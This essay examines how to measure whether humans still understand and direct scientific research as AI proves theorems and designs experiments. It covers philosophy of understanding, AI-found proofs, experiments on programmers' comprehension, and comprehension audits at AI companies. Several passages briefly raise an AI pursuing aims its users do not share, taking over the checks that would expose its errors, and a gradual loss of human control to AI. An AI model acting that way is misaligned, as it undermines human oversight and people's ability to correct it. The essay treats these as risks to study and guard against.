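# Measuring whether humans still understand and direct scientific research

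## What does it mean for humans to understand and direct science?

Scientists have always relied on results they did not check and instruments they could not fully explain, but someone else could usually check or explain them. AI systems now prove theorems, predict protein structures and design experiments, and part of what they produce is correct although nobody can explain why. Measuring whether humans still understand and direct science means finding out how large that part is, whether people could check or rebuild the work without the AI, and whether people still decide what scientists study.

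Gravitational-wave detectors compare the lengths of two long arms to within less than the width of a proton to register ripples in space-time from events such as the collision of two black holes. Hundreds of researchers have spent decades refining them. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023), Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari used an AI search program to look for better arrangements of the available parts, and they published 50 designs that should be more sensitive than the best human ones. Anyone can test that claim with independent simulation software, but explaining the designs is harder. Krenn and Champion (2026) report in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* that after half a year of analysis, the team could compute the designs by hand but "failed to understand why they worked".

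Adhikari's team did eventually make sense of one design, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*. It took them months to understand the design, in which light circulates in an extra three-kilometre ring before leaving the instrument. The ring probably uses a method of reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had identified decades earlier and nobody had tried. To describe this situation properly, we would need to measure how many of the 50 designs somebody can now explain, how long each explanation took, and how well the group could keep improving detectors without the program. We would also need to know who chose sensitivity as the thing to improve.

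### Knowing that it works and understanding why

All of these questions bear on human epistemic agency ("epistemic" means to do with knowledge), which is people's capacity, as a community, to form, check and revise scientific beliefs for reasons they grasp, and to choose what to investigate. The definition includes "for reasons they grasp" because people can hold many correct beliefs without understanding why they are correct.

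A person can know that a treatment works without understanding how. Clinical trials show that lithium works as a psychiatric treatment, but nobody fully knows how, and the same was true of general anaesthesia for more than a century. A doctor who prescribes lithium knows that it works because a reliable source told her, which is how most people know most things. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard argues that testimony can pass on knowledge, but that a person has to achieve understanding herself. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard making a similar point. When you understand a thing, Buzzard says, you "make it fit in your brain", and afterwards you can work the result out again from the idea alone.

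The philosopher Henk de Regt ties understanding to skill, which is easier to measure than a private state of mind. Under the criterion he and Dennis Dieks proposed in 2005, scientists understand a phenomenon when they have a theory of it and can recognise the theory's characteristic consequences without doing an exact calculation. Someone who understands gases, for example, can tell without solving an equation that a sealed can will burst on a fire. The detector team could do the calculation but could not recognise the consequences without it. The criterion led Krenn's group to write Theseus, a program that represents quantum-optics experiments as simplified graphs so that a physicist can spot the idea in a machine-made solution and reuse it elsewhere.

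*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) defines understanding as a sufficiently accurate and connected grasp of a subject, and distinguishes understanding a phenomenon from understanding how an AI generates its outputs. Someone might fully understand how the search program works and still find the detectors as puzzling as before.

Philosophers disagree about how much of science's purpose lies in understanding. Alexander Bird holds that science progresses by accumulating knowledge, so each correct new result counts. Finnur Dellsén holds that it progresses when scientists grasp how to explain or predict more of the world. The two views rarely differed on what counted as progress while people had to understand a result to find it, but they differ greatly on how much progress an archive of correct answers that nobody can explain would represent.

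### Why the unit is a community

In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) side with Dellsén and turn the idea into a standard by which a field could be judged. Hoda Heidari works on machine learning and Aydin Mohseni is a philosopher, both at Carnegie Mellon University. They assume for the sake of argument that AI already outperforms people at the core tasks of science. Even then, they want to preserve durable collective human understanding, meaning a community's shared grasp of how and why the world works. The community shows this grasp by explaining, predicting and contesting claims. Its members hold the understanding collectively, and it lasts only if they pass on these abilities to newcomers.

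Heidari and Mohseni attribute understanding to a community because no individual could meet their standard. Live Science reports that mathematics already has papers with twenty authors who each understand only their own part. Another reason is that scientific objectivity, according to the philosopher Helen Longino, comes from criticism among people who see things differently, which even the best expert cannot supply alone. But Kenneth Boyd warns that if no particular member has to grasp anything, saying "the group understands" means nothing. Heidari and Mohseni therefore require that human members hold the pieces between them and that the community as a whole can check and contest the result. A database full of answers does not qualify. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* calls it a resource that still needs usable connections to what people can do.

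The minimum requirement, then, is that at least one person understands the science. A biologist who could not compute by hand what her statistics software computes depends on a statistician who could, and she can question him. If no such person exists, nobody can answer her questions, object to an answer or teach it to a student. This is still a weak requirement, because that one person may retire and is a poor critic of his own view.

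Heidari and Mohseni divide understanding into three dimensions:

- **Comprehension** is the ability to explain a result's claims, assumptions, methods and limits.
- **Critical assessment** is the ability to challenge a result and, where warranted, reject it.
- **Capability retention** is a community's continued ability to do and check the work without depending on a particular AI system.

The detector case suggests that people can have some of these without fully having the others. The physicists could list the parts of each design and calculate its sensitivity, but they could not explain the idea behind some designs, so their comprehension was partial. They could have rejected a bad design because an independent simulation would have exposed it, although a simulation covers only the effects its programmers included. They also retain the capability to design detectors for now, since physicists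 designed the existing ones without any such program. Heidari and Mohseni expect comprehension to remain feasible in many cases, but think that heavy reliance on AI will more readily weaken critical assessment and capability retention.

### Human direction

A community could understand much of science without directing any of it. Krenn and Champion recall a Ted Chiang short story in which genetically modified "metahumans" do all the original research and the remaining human scientists spend their time interpreting it. Heidari and Mohseni imagine the opposite, where people still choose the questions but understand none of the answers, because an oracle answers every question correctly without giving reasons.

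Human direction requires accountable people, not AI, to decide which questions matter and what findings mean. Heidari and Mohseni divide this authority between two groups. Stakeholders (human institutions and the communities that research affects) set the goals, priorities and uses of research. Researchers judge hypotheses, methods and interpretations, and answer to other scientists for those judgments. These roles overlap, so the two groups sometimes have to decide together. For example, how much evidence is enough to call a drug safe is partly a statistical question, but it also depends on how bad a mistake would be and for whom.

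One argument against letting a sufficiently well-informed AI choose what is significant in science draws on the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who holds that the people affected settle this by deliberating about it. By this argument, an AI's choice could not replace their deliberation, just as a perfect prediction of an election could not replace the vote.

Being "accountable" requires more than being present somewhere in the process. In Heidari and Mohseni's scheme, a named researcher answers for each question, can state her reasons for pursuing it, and has real authority to turn down what the AI proposes. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the literature on human control of machines. A human in the loop may neither influence the system nor understand it. Full control requires a system that responds to the relevant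 human reasons, and people whose own understanding connects to how the system decides.

### Verified and understood findings

The difference between checking a result and understanding it is clearest in mathematics, where checking can be entirely mechanical. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, restates the definition David Hilbert gave about a century ago, that a proof is a sequence of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A formal proof spells out every step in an artificial language. The best-known such language is Lean, where a small program checks each step of a proof and rejects the proof if any step fails. This eases what the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a trust bottleneck. No mathematician can verify everything she builds on, so she relies on authors she knows and journals she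 trusts, but with a formal proof she no longer has to. People still have to trust the checker and judge whether the formal statement matches the theorem they had in mind, but nobody has to follow the argument.

A computer proof can establish a theorem without explaining why it is true. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that if every positive whole number is coloured red or blue, some three numbers of the same colour must satisfy *a*² + *b*² = *c*². The numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured to avoid such a triple, but adding 7,825 makes this impossible. The proof fills almost 200 terabytes. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a further check, covering a million separate cases, by a program that had itself been formally proved correct. The theorem was about as certain as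 mathematics gets, but Kullmann said in an article on the UT Austin website that the computation gave no underlying reason why the colouring is impossible and no hint of whether 7,825 is significant.

Heidari and Mohseni call a finding "verified" if somebody has checked its correctness by methods the community accepts, such as replication, clinical trials or formal proof. They call a verified finding "understood" if members of the human community can also explain, defend and contest it. Lithium's effect is verified but not yet understood, as the colouring theorem was for ten years.

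Leng (2026), in *A new proof of two-color partition regularity of Pythagorean triples*, then published an argument of a few pages. It assigns +1 to red numbers and −1 to blue ones. For any three numbers that are not all the same colour, the products of each pair of these values add up to −1. If no triple with *a*² + *b*² = *d*² had a single colour, this sum would be −1 for every such triple, and so would its average. Leng averages the sum over a carefully chosen family of triples and shows, with tools from earlier work on such equations, that the average is a sum of squares. A sum of squares cannot equal −1, so some triple must have a single colour. A specialist can explain this argument, look for flaws in it and try it on other equations. ChatGPT found the proof and Leng rewrote it in more detail, so a machine's authorship does not by itself put a result beyond human understanding. The argument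 still does not explain the number 7,825, because it gives no idea how soon a single-coloured triple must appear.

Sometimes the wait is much shorter. The Jacobian conjecture, posed in 1939, concerned rules that turn one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. The conjecture was that if such a rule is reversible near every point, it is reversible as a whole. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, using Anthropic's model Claude Fable, announced a counterexample in three variables, a rule that is reversible near every point but sends three different points to the same place. A brief calculation confirms it. Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Roytburg that one could check the result, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story".

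An explanation appeared within the week. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that the formula at first looks like a "massive miracle", because more than a thousand coefficients have to cancel at once. He found that it comes from something close to school algebra, the multiplication of a linear expression by a quadratic one. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them can serve as the linear part, so three different inputs give the same product. But if one input changes very slightly, its linear factor remains identifiable, so inputs close to one another never give the same product. One step still rests on a computation for which Tao says he has no satisfying geometric reason. With Claude's assistance, Gao (2026) extended the geometric construction to every dimension above two in *Counterexamples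 to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*. This is roughly what one would look for under de Regt's criterion.

Nothing comparable has yet happened to the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is millions of lines of Lean, and *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it has been confirmed as correct but is almost unreadable.

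### What an indicator is

Nobody can observe understanding directly, so people have to track it with an indicator, an observable quantity that stands in for something they cannot observe, as a doctor uses temperature to track an infection. Heidari and Mohseni suggest tracking a field's dependence on AI by the gap between its verified findings and its understood ones. This gap needs careful interpretation. Suppose a field verifies 100 results a year, of which its members can explain 90. With AI it verifies 1,000, and they can explain 300. People now understand over three times as many new results, but the share they understand has dropped from 90 to 30 per cent. Whether the field has gained or lost depends on which of those figures the indicator is meant to track.

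A proxy is a quantity that stands in for another because it is easier to measure, and it is valid to the extent that it tracks the thing it stands in for. Krenn and Champion give an example from their own field, where programmers want a computable version of surprise. Shannon's surprisal measures how improbable an observation was, while Bayesian surprise measures how far the observation shifts one's beliefs. Each frame of static on an untuned television is wildly improbable but changes nobody's mind, so it has very high surprisal and almost no Bayesian surprise. They add that neither measure captures the emotion that psychologists study. For understanding, they recast de Regt's criterion as a test of whether someone can teach the idea to another person. This looks like a fairly valid measure, but it cannot be run on a large scale. Papers can be counted on a large scale, but the count is a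 less valid measure of understanding.

A measurement also needs a baseline from before the change causing concern. Few physicists could ever derive every result their instruments rely on, so a 2026 survey that finds large gaps in understanding proves little unless somebody knows how large the gaps were in 2016. Heidari and Mohseni accept that understanding was never complete and say the direction of change is what matters.

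Indicators also differ in whether they change before a loss (leading indicators) or after it (lagging indicators). If fewer doctoral students each year can carry out an analysis without AI, that is a leading indicator of a field's ability to work unaided. If a laboratory has to stop work when its AI system goes down, that is a lagging indicator. The lagging indicator is more convincing evidence, but by the time it appears, the people who could have taught the skill may have left.

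Three things need indicators of this kind: comprehension, independent capability, and direction. Comprehension is whether the people responsible for a result can explain it. Independent capability combines critical assessment and capability retention, since both depend on what people can do without the AI's help. Direction may be the hardest to observe, because a grant application names the same researcher whether she thought of the question herself or accepted the top item on an AI's list.

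## Does it matter who understands, if the results are correct?

An indicator may show that fewer people can explain a field's results, but it cannot show whether that is a loss. A biologist who uses a dependable prediction she cannot explain has lost nothing if only correctness matters, but her work is unfinished if science also exists so that people understand the world. Philosophers debated a version of this question long before current AI systems, because scientists already relied on one another for most of what they believed.

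### The case for relying on what nobody understands

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) begins with how little evidence any of us has for our own beliefs. Hardwig believed that smoking causes lung cancer without having seen the data, and he believed in relativity although he had struggled with first-year calculus. He had good reasons to think that other people had good reasons for these beliefs. He argues that this is enough for rational belief, and that a layman who insists on thinking for himself will often end up with worse beliefs than one who defers to experts.

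Scientists are laymen in much of their own work. Hardwig's example is a 1983 particle-physics paper with 99 authors. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. Five groups then searched the pictures and found 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how the team reached a given number in the paper. Hardwig argues that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, and perhaps without fully understanding it, or only the community knows it.

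Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, sees a problem with extending the standard account of trust in science to AI. On that account, scientists can depend on work they cannot follow because they trust the colleagues who did it, and this kind of trust is possible only between agents who can answer for what they do. An AI system cannot answer for its part of the work, and if nobody understands how the system works, no colleague can answer for that part either.

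Ortmann replies in *Of opaque oracles* (2025) with the example of AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. He argues that biologists need compelling empirical evidence that the program is reliable for the purpose at hand, and trustworthy researchers who tested it properly. He does not think they also need to trust somebody who understands everything the program learned in training.

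I find this persuasive as an account of when scientists may rely on a system, though it does not show that nothing has changed.

Hardwig distinguished evidence for a claim from reasons to think its source is competent, and he required a chain of deference to end with someone who has the evidence. With an opaque predictor, the chain ends with testers who have the predictor's track record, which is a reason to think the predictor is reliable rather than evidence for the claim itself. Duede (2022) accordingly argues in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that the principles entitling scientists to rely on deep learning are philosophically new.

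Other philosophers accept that scientific knowledge can exceed what scientists understand. According to the blog Crooked Timber (2026), Paul Humphreys, who wrote about computer simulation, realised some thirty years ago that a neural network can be inscrutable and still useful for gaining knowledge. The physicist Iulia Georgescu, in *Science Needs Scientists*, quotes his conclusion that simulation brings a "shift of emphasis in the scientific enterprise away from humans". *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, a 2025 paper on AlphaFold, goes further, arguing that scientific knowledge can be strongly opaque to people. It draws on Alexander Bird's view that scientific knowledge need not belong to individuals.

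Waiting for an explanation might not help. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) models explanation as a search for a path through a network of knowledge. It finds that a more knowledgeable explainer can have more trouble explaining an insight, even when communication is perfect and both sides want the same thing. The result comes from a model rather than from people trying to learn, but if it holds in practice, there will be some correct results that people can't understand however long they work on them.

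Waiting can also lead to deaths. Suppose a disease kills 50,000 people a year and fully automated research would find a cure two years sooner than research that people can follow. Insisting on the slower research could then lead to 100,000 more deaths, and few patients would accept that a scientist's understanding justified them.

### Why reliability might not be enough

Heidari and Mohseni give three rationales for keeping human understanding as an aim of science. The intrinsic rationale is that understanding is an achievement worth having for its own sake. Botvinick and Gershman take a similar view in their contribution to *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (2025). They allow that accurate predictions without any grasp of the mechanism might satisfy an engineer, but they think basic science would give up its purpose if it settled for them.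 Terence Tao, in an interview that Crooked Timber quotes, compared AI tools to a helicopter that drops you at your destination, when reaching it was only part of the journey's value. These arguments won't persuade someone who only wants research to produce results such as a cure, and no measurement could settle the disagreement.

Understanding has instrumental value because people who understand a system can anticipate, diagnose and correct its failures. An AI that has been accurate so far may fail in a new domain or pursue aims its users do not share, and checking for either requires something other than the AI itself. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) supports part of this argument. It finds that the methods scientists use to make generative AI reliable draw on established knowledge of the thing under study, and that without such knowledge a reliable procedure may be impossible.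 The reliability Ortmann asks for therefore depends partly on what people already understood.

The third rationale is collective self-determination. A society governs its world only if its members can decide together what to pursue, and they cannot contest or correct what they do not understand. Evans and Duede argue in *After science* (2025) that humans' ability to control nature is beginning to outpace their understanding of it. Curiosity used to drive people to understand nature, and control often followed. They warn that if control arrives without understanding, scientists may lose some of the curiosity that leads them to new questions. This forecast about scientists' motives would need evidence from scientists to confirm it.

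*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how a society could lose control without anyone seizing it. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need human work and thought. A state funded by oil instead of taxes has less reason to listen to its citizens, and AI could free many institutions from their dependence on people in the same way. People might remain prosperous throughout, so rising output would not show that they had lost control.

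Kulveit and colleagues mention research only as an area where someone could make an analogous argument. The analogy would be that companies and governments listen to scientists because they cannot get results without them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. The argument about science also depends on that assumption, and on the further assumption that scientists have influence because they are needed.

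### Does a proof have to be intelligible?

In mathematics, the dispute extends to the definition of a proof. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (2026), argue that mathematicians should be able to understand a proof and share it with one another. They reason that a proof lets a reader believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because in principle she can check the argument herself. The Hilbert definition that Nesterov restates does not require a proof to be understandable or shareable.

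Duede's earlier work makes it hard to base the case on certainty. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, ask whether a computer's output can give us mathematical knowledge that rests on reasoning alone, rather than on something like an experiment. Following the philosopher Tyler Burge, they compare the computer to memory. A mathematician who remembers proving a lemma this morning can use it without first testing her memory. She relies on the reasoning she remembers, unless she has cause to doubt it. Trusting a thermometer, by contrast, involves more than reasoning.

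Duede and Davey argue that a computer program is like memory if its users understand the steps it follows, as with the program used to prove the four-colour theorem. A neural network is not like memory, because nobody knows what procedure it follows. But if a transparent proof checker examines the network's output, people can gain knowledge by reasoning alone, even of a theorem whose proof is too long for any human to survey. By this argument, mathematicians could know that the Riemann hypothesis is true without having the ideas that would explain it.

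The intelligibility requirement is easier to defend by pointing to what proofs do for mathematicians. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) defends it this way, arguing that even a sound AI proof has no value unless it stimulates mathematicians as a colleague's work would. An anonymous reviewer objected that a well-written AI proof of a hard conjecture is worth more than one that a lone genius never shares. This is consistent with the paper's position, since only the shared proof could stimulate anyone. But "no value" still seems too strong. Mathematicians have proved many theorems by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and a correct proof of it would establish those theorems unconditionally, even if no one could understand the proof.

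The choice of definition would change a count of solved problems, because the Riemann hypothesis would count as proved under Hilbert's definition but not under De Toffoli and Duede's. Recording it as verified but not yet understood would preserve both facts.

### Which replies depend on doubts about AI?

Heidari and Mohseni assume that AI outperforms people at science, but not that anyone has independently confirmed its reliability or its aims. They concede that the instrumental rationale would weaken if people could verify that AI systems shared human aims, though the other two rationales would not. Some of their replies to objections will therefore hold for longer than others.

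Their best reply to the argument about lost lives is that doctors could use a treatment that has passed clinical trials while researchers continue to investigate why it works. This reply holds however reliable AI becomes. Treatment isn't delayed, but, as they acknowledge, the research still takes money that could have gone towards finding another treatment. They also argue that the consequences of using something nobody understands are harder to foresee and correct, and that human survival could ultimately depend on people being able to rebuild or replace the systems they rely on. Independent evidence that AI is safe and reliable would weaken these last two arguments, although a reliable system can still become unavailable.

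When research cannot wait, Heidari and Mohseni would suspend the requirement of understanding if the stakes are exceptional, the affected communities or their representatives democratically approve the suspension, researchers disclose it, and explaining the results later gets priority. People would still direct the research. This is a substantial concession, and it may be hard to apply, because an emergency that leaves no time for understanding may leave little time for a democratic decision.

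They answer the objection that scientists have always depended on others by saying that people can question a human expert and hold her to account. If the purpose of questioning is to catch mistakes, it is less necessary once a system has been shown to be reliable. But they also claim that understanding is an aim in its own right. Ortmann's argument doesn't address that claim, because it concerns when scientists may rely on a system.

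Another objection is that AI systems could become members of the scientific community. A reader of Georgescu's essay asked what human scientists have that another layer of AI tools for applying discoveries would lack. Heidari and Mohseni answer that an AI's understanding would still not be human understanding, which is the aim they defend. This reply holds however much AI improves, but it will not persuade someone who doubts that the aim has to be human. The self-determination rationale is a stronger argument for such a person, because people cannot contest what only machines understand. Heidari and Mohseni also note that AI systems cannot currently be sanctioned the way members of a profession can, and accept that this might change.

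Finally, science routinely loses understanding, as when researchers stop doing by hand what their software does. Heidari and Mohseni reply that this understanding used to pass to other people, such as toolmakers and specialists, whereas AI can take over a task without leaving anyone who understands it. This could be tested in each field by looking for people who still understand the task. They add that AI can also take over the checks that would let people notice its errors. This point is weaker if people have another way to confirm that the AI is reliable.

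Such confirmation has to be repeated, however, because models change and scientists apply them to new problems. *Grounds for trust* (2019) argues that when people cannot inspect a computation, they must establish its reliability through procedures outside it. Someone must be competent to choose and run them. Formal proof comes closest to an exception, since people can use the same checker on each new proof.

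### What each view would measure

Someone who cares only about reliability needs to measure error rates, which requires correct answers from a source other than the AI. If a tester checks 3,000 randomly chosen predictions and finds no errors, she can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about one in 1,000. This figure applies only to the kind of case she sampled. She would also need to record how much new uses differ from the tested ones, and how many people can still carry out the tests without the AI.

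Someone who values understanding as well as correct results needs evidence that people understand the research, and the kind of evidence depends on why they value it. If their reason is instrumental, they need to know whether people can find and diagnose errors, especially where a failure would be serious. If their reason is intrinsic, they need to know how many findings people can explain, and how well. If their reason is self-determination, they need evidence that the people affected by research can challenge a finding and change what scientists do next.

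Suppose an AI tool takes over a laboratory task with an error rate of one in 1,000, and ten years later the last specialist who can explain the task retires. An indicator of human understanding would fall when she leaves, but an indicator of reliability alone would not change, because the error rate stays the same. The laboratory also becomes less safe if nobody else can test the tool on new kinds of cases. This matters even to someone who cares only about reliability, because nobody can check whether the old error rate holds for those cases.

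## How can human understanding of a result be tested?

People judge their own understanding badly, so asking them whether they understand a result, though the easiest test, is unreliable. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this in 2002, as *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes. They taught participants a seven-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and asked them to rate how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener. The participants then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items than they had before.

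People tend to overestimate how well they understand how things work, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, for film plots, or for procedures such as cooking pasta. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may be confusing knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. Someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to connect her phone to it, not to learn about short-range radio. A biologist who uses a prediction program every day could similarly mistake her skill in using it for an understanding of how it works.

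Psychologists have found the illusion in experts as well as novices, and *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that it may affect scientific thinking too. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) suggests that science works anyway because scientists learn to draw on what other people understand. This makes a scientist's report of her own understanding harder to interpret, because she may be reporting what her colleagues understand.

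In some experiments, people have overestimated their own understanding. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) describes one in which participants rated their understanding of a phenomenon higher after learning that scientists understood it well, although they had learned nothing about how it worked. In other studies, people who searched the internet for explanations overestimated their own knowledge, and so did students who answered test questions with an AI's help.

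Messeri and Crockett expect scientists who rely on AI to be prone to three illusions. Under the illusion of explanatory depth, a scientist whose model predicts something with 97 per cent accuracy believes she understands it better than she does. Under the illusion of exploratory breadth, scientists believe they are considering every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those that AI tools can test. Under the illusion of objectivity, they believe that an AI tool has no point of view, or represents everyone's, when it reflects the views of its developers and those in its training data. The evidence for the illusion of explanatory depth comes from experiments, though mostly on people who were not scientists. Messeri and Crockett predict that the other two illusions would arise if AI tools came to dominate research. Testing individual scientists would not reveal these two, since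 a scientist could explain every result in her field without noticing which questions nobody had asked.

In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) doubts that an incomplete explanation is enough to show that scientists have an illusion of understanding, because every explanation is incomplete. He recommends tools such as preregistration, in which researchers record their predictions and planned analysis before they see the data. If a prediction is wrong, they can see where their understanding fails. Most tests of understanding are similar, in that people have to do something they could not do, or would do badly, if they only felt that they understood.

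### What someone who understands can do

*Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2024) defends this approach in general terms. Henk de Regt, whose criterion appeared earlier, is one of its four authors. The paper adopts his view that understanding is a skill, and argues that examiners can therefore observe it, as teachers do when they set an exam.

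The proposed Scientific Understanding Benchmark has three levels of question. What-questions, such as "what is the charge of the electron?", test whether someone has the relevant information. Why-questions, such as "why is charge conserved?", test whether they can put information together into an explanation. W-questions are about how things would differ under other circumstances, and answering them requires using the explanation and knowing where it stops applying. Someone who can answer the w-questions should also be able to answer the why-questions, but the reverse doesn't hold. The benchmark would therefore measure how well a person understands rather than whether they do.

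The simplest way to test whether someone understands why the sealed can bursts on a fire is to ask her to explain it without help. She might say that heated gas molecules move faster and hit the walls harder. But she could have memorised that sentence, so an examiner might also ask what would happen if the can had a hole in it, or if it had started with twice as much air. Under de Regt's criterion, she should be able to say roughly what would happen without calculating anything.

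Passing that test is stronger evidence that someone understands a theory than failing it is that they don't. Barman and colleagues point out that de Regt's criterion is a sufficient condition for finding a theory intelligible, not a necessary one, and that it suits mathematical theories best. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) applies the criterion to biology, where a good visualisation can help researchers see what a model implies. A biologist might fail the test when given a table of numbers but pass it when shown a picture of the same data.

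An examiner can also give a wrong explanation, such as that the can bursts because each molecule swells as it heats up, and see whether the person objects. This tests what Heidari and Mohseni call critical assessment, which a fluent explanation does not establish. Finally, she can set a new problem that depends on the same idea, such as why a balloon shrinks in a freezer. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which programmers who let an AI steer their work completed their tasks. But they were significantly worse at explaining what they had done and at applying it to other problems, which checking only the finished tasks would not have revealed.

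The results of all these tests depend on what help the person may use. Barman and colleagues intend their benchmark for people, machines, and people working with a machine. That is reasonable for comparing the three, but if a scientist consults an AI during the test, her score measures the two of them together. Banning all aids would be too strict, since a physicist can understand her data without memorising it. A workable rule is to let people look things up but require them to do the reasoning themselves.

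*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) turns several of these tests into a procedure for whoever decides whether to deploy an AI system. The decision-maker writes a Personal Understanding Statement, in which she claims to understand enough to decide. To support this claim, she has to show that she can reason through the case for safety, explain it, predict how it would change, challenge it and revise it. The proposed tests include defending the case without an AI's help and responding to an AI's plausible but flawed argument. She also lists what she does not understand and says whether her decision depends on it. This list is a good idea because it makes admitting ignorance part of the job. Barrett and colleagues devised tests for a fictional robotics company but have not yet tried them on a decision-maker.

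### Finding errors in your own code

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, November 2026) reports an experiment on how well programmers understand code they produced with a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, compared with code they wrote themselves.

Thirty-five students, academics and professional developers completed the experiment. Each received three small Java programming tasks, such as converting percentages into grades. They did one task alone and one with a chatbot, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied which task went with which condition. They also told participants the study was about code quality and efficiency, so that nobody would study the code harder than usual.

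The researchers then planted errors, for example by changing a plus to a minus or increasing or decreasing a number by one. They put four in each of the participant's two programs and five in a ready-made solution to the third task, and timed the participant's search for them. The time per error below is an estimate from a statistical model that accounts for differences between participants and tasks.

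| | Written alone | Written with a chatbot | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Seconds per error found | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |
| Share of marked errors that were not errors | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

The last row matters because someone could find every error by marking every line. Here, the false alarms and the missed errors support the same conclusion.

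Participants understood code they had written alone best, but the gap between that and code they had prompted a chatbot to write was small and uncertain. They took about 22 per cent less time to find each error in their own code, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 38 per cent. The gap between the chatbot's code and unseen code was much larger, so people apparently learn a good deal by prompting a chatbot and checking its output. How they use the chatbot also seems to matter, since in an exploratory analysis, participants who pasted in the task description and kept most of the generated code took longer to find errors.

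For tasks this small, using the chatbot was arguably worthwhile. It saved about ten minutes of programming, and participants then spent about half a minute longer looking for errors, although they also missed more of them. One participant described checking the generated code this way: "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self." The experiment doesn't show how large that problem becomes in a system of a million lines.

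The test also measures memory. Participants said they had found 59 per cent of the errors in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34 per cent in the chatbot's code. You can remember that a line contained a plus sign without knowing why it was there. Researchers could separate memory from understanding by asking participants to explain what each error would do, or by testing them months later.

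Self-ratings predicted performance better here than Rozenblit and Keil's findings might suggest. Programmers who rated their understanding one point higher on a five-point scale took about 20 per cent less time per error. But 18 of the 33 who gave ratings rated their understanding of both programs the same. They were also rating a short program minutes after finishing it, which is probably close to the easiest case for judging one's own understanding.

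The chatbot was a fairly small model that participants had to consult step by step, but many programmers now hand whole tasks to AI agents. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which 54 students built websites. Students who used a coding agent scored substantially lower on questions about their own code than those who used a chatbot. The November results may therefore understate how much understanding people lose when they delegate more.

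### Comprehension audits

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) proposed making a test of human understanding a condition for continuing research at AI companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least three-quarters of their new code. The paper quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Other researchers had already suggested a minimum threshold of comprehension, but not a procedure for AI companies to enforce one.

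A comprehension audit is an independent oral examination of the people responsible for a piece of research, much like a doctoral thesis defence. The auditors examine a "contribution", a unit of work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a finished experiment or a new way of training a model. A contribution might consist of hundreds of separate AI runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted its results must answer for all of it, however much the AI did.

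Auditors, preferably from outside the company, pick some contributions to examine at random and others because the work is important or nobody seems to have read it closely. They study the code, experiments and records before telling the team about the audit. They then schedule a meeting with the team soon enough that nobody has time to learn the work from scratch.

The meeting lasts up to about ninety minutes. Team members may use software, including AI, to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or compose answers. If an answer depends on something they learned after finishing the work, they must say so, because the auditors want to know what the team understood when it approved the work.

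The auditors expect deep understanding of the design, how the code behaves and how the team made its research decisions, and good familiarity with the main findings and the analysis of results. They expect only limited understanding of a trained model's internals and the root causes of its behaviour, since nobody in the industry understands these well.

This makes the scheme feasible, but it also means a team could pass without knowing why its model behaves as it does. That is roughly the position of the physicists who could list every part of a gravitational-wave detector but couldn't say why it worked. The scheme also requires more understanding of the code than of the findings. That makes sense for preventing the release of unsafe systems, but an audit of scientific understanding would probably need to put more emphasis on the findings.

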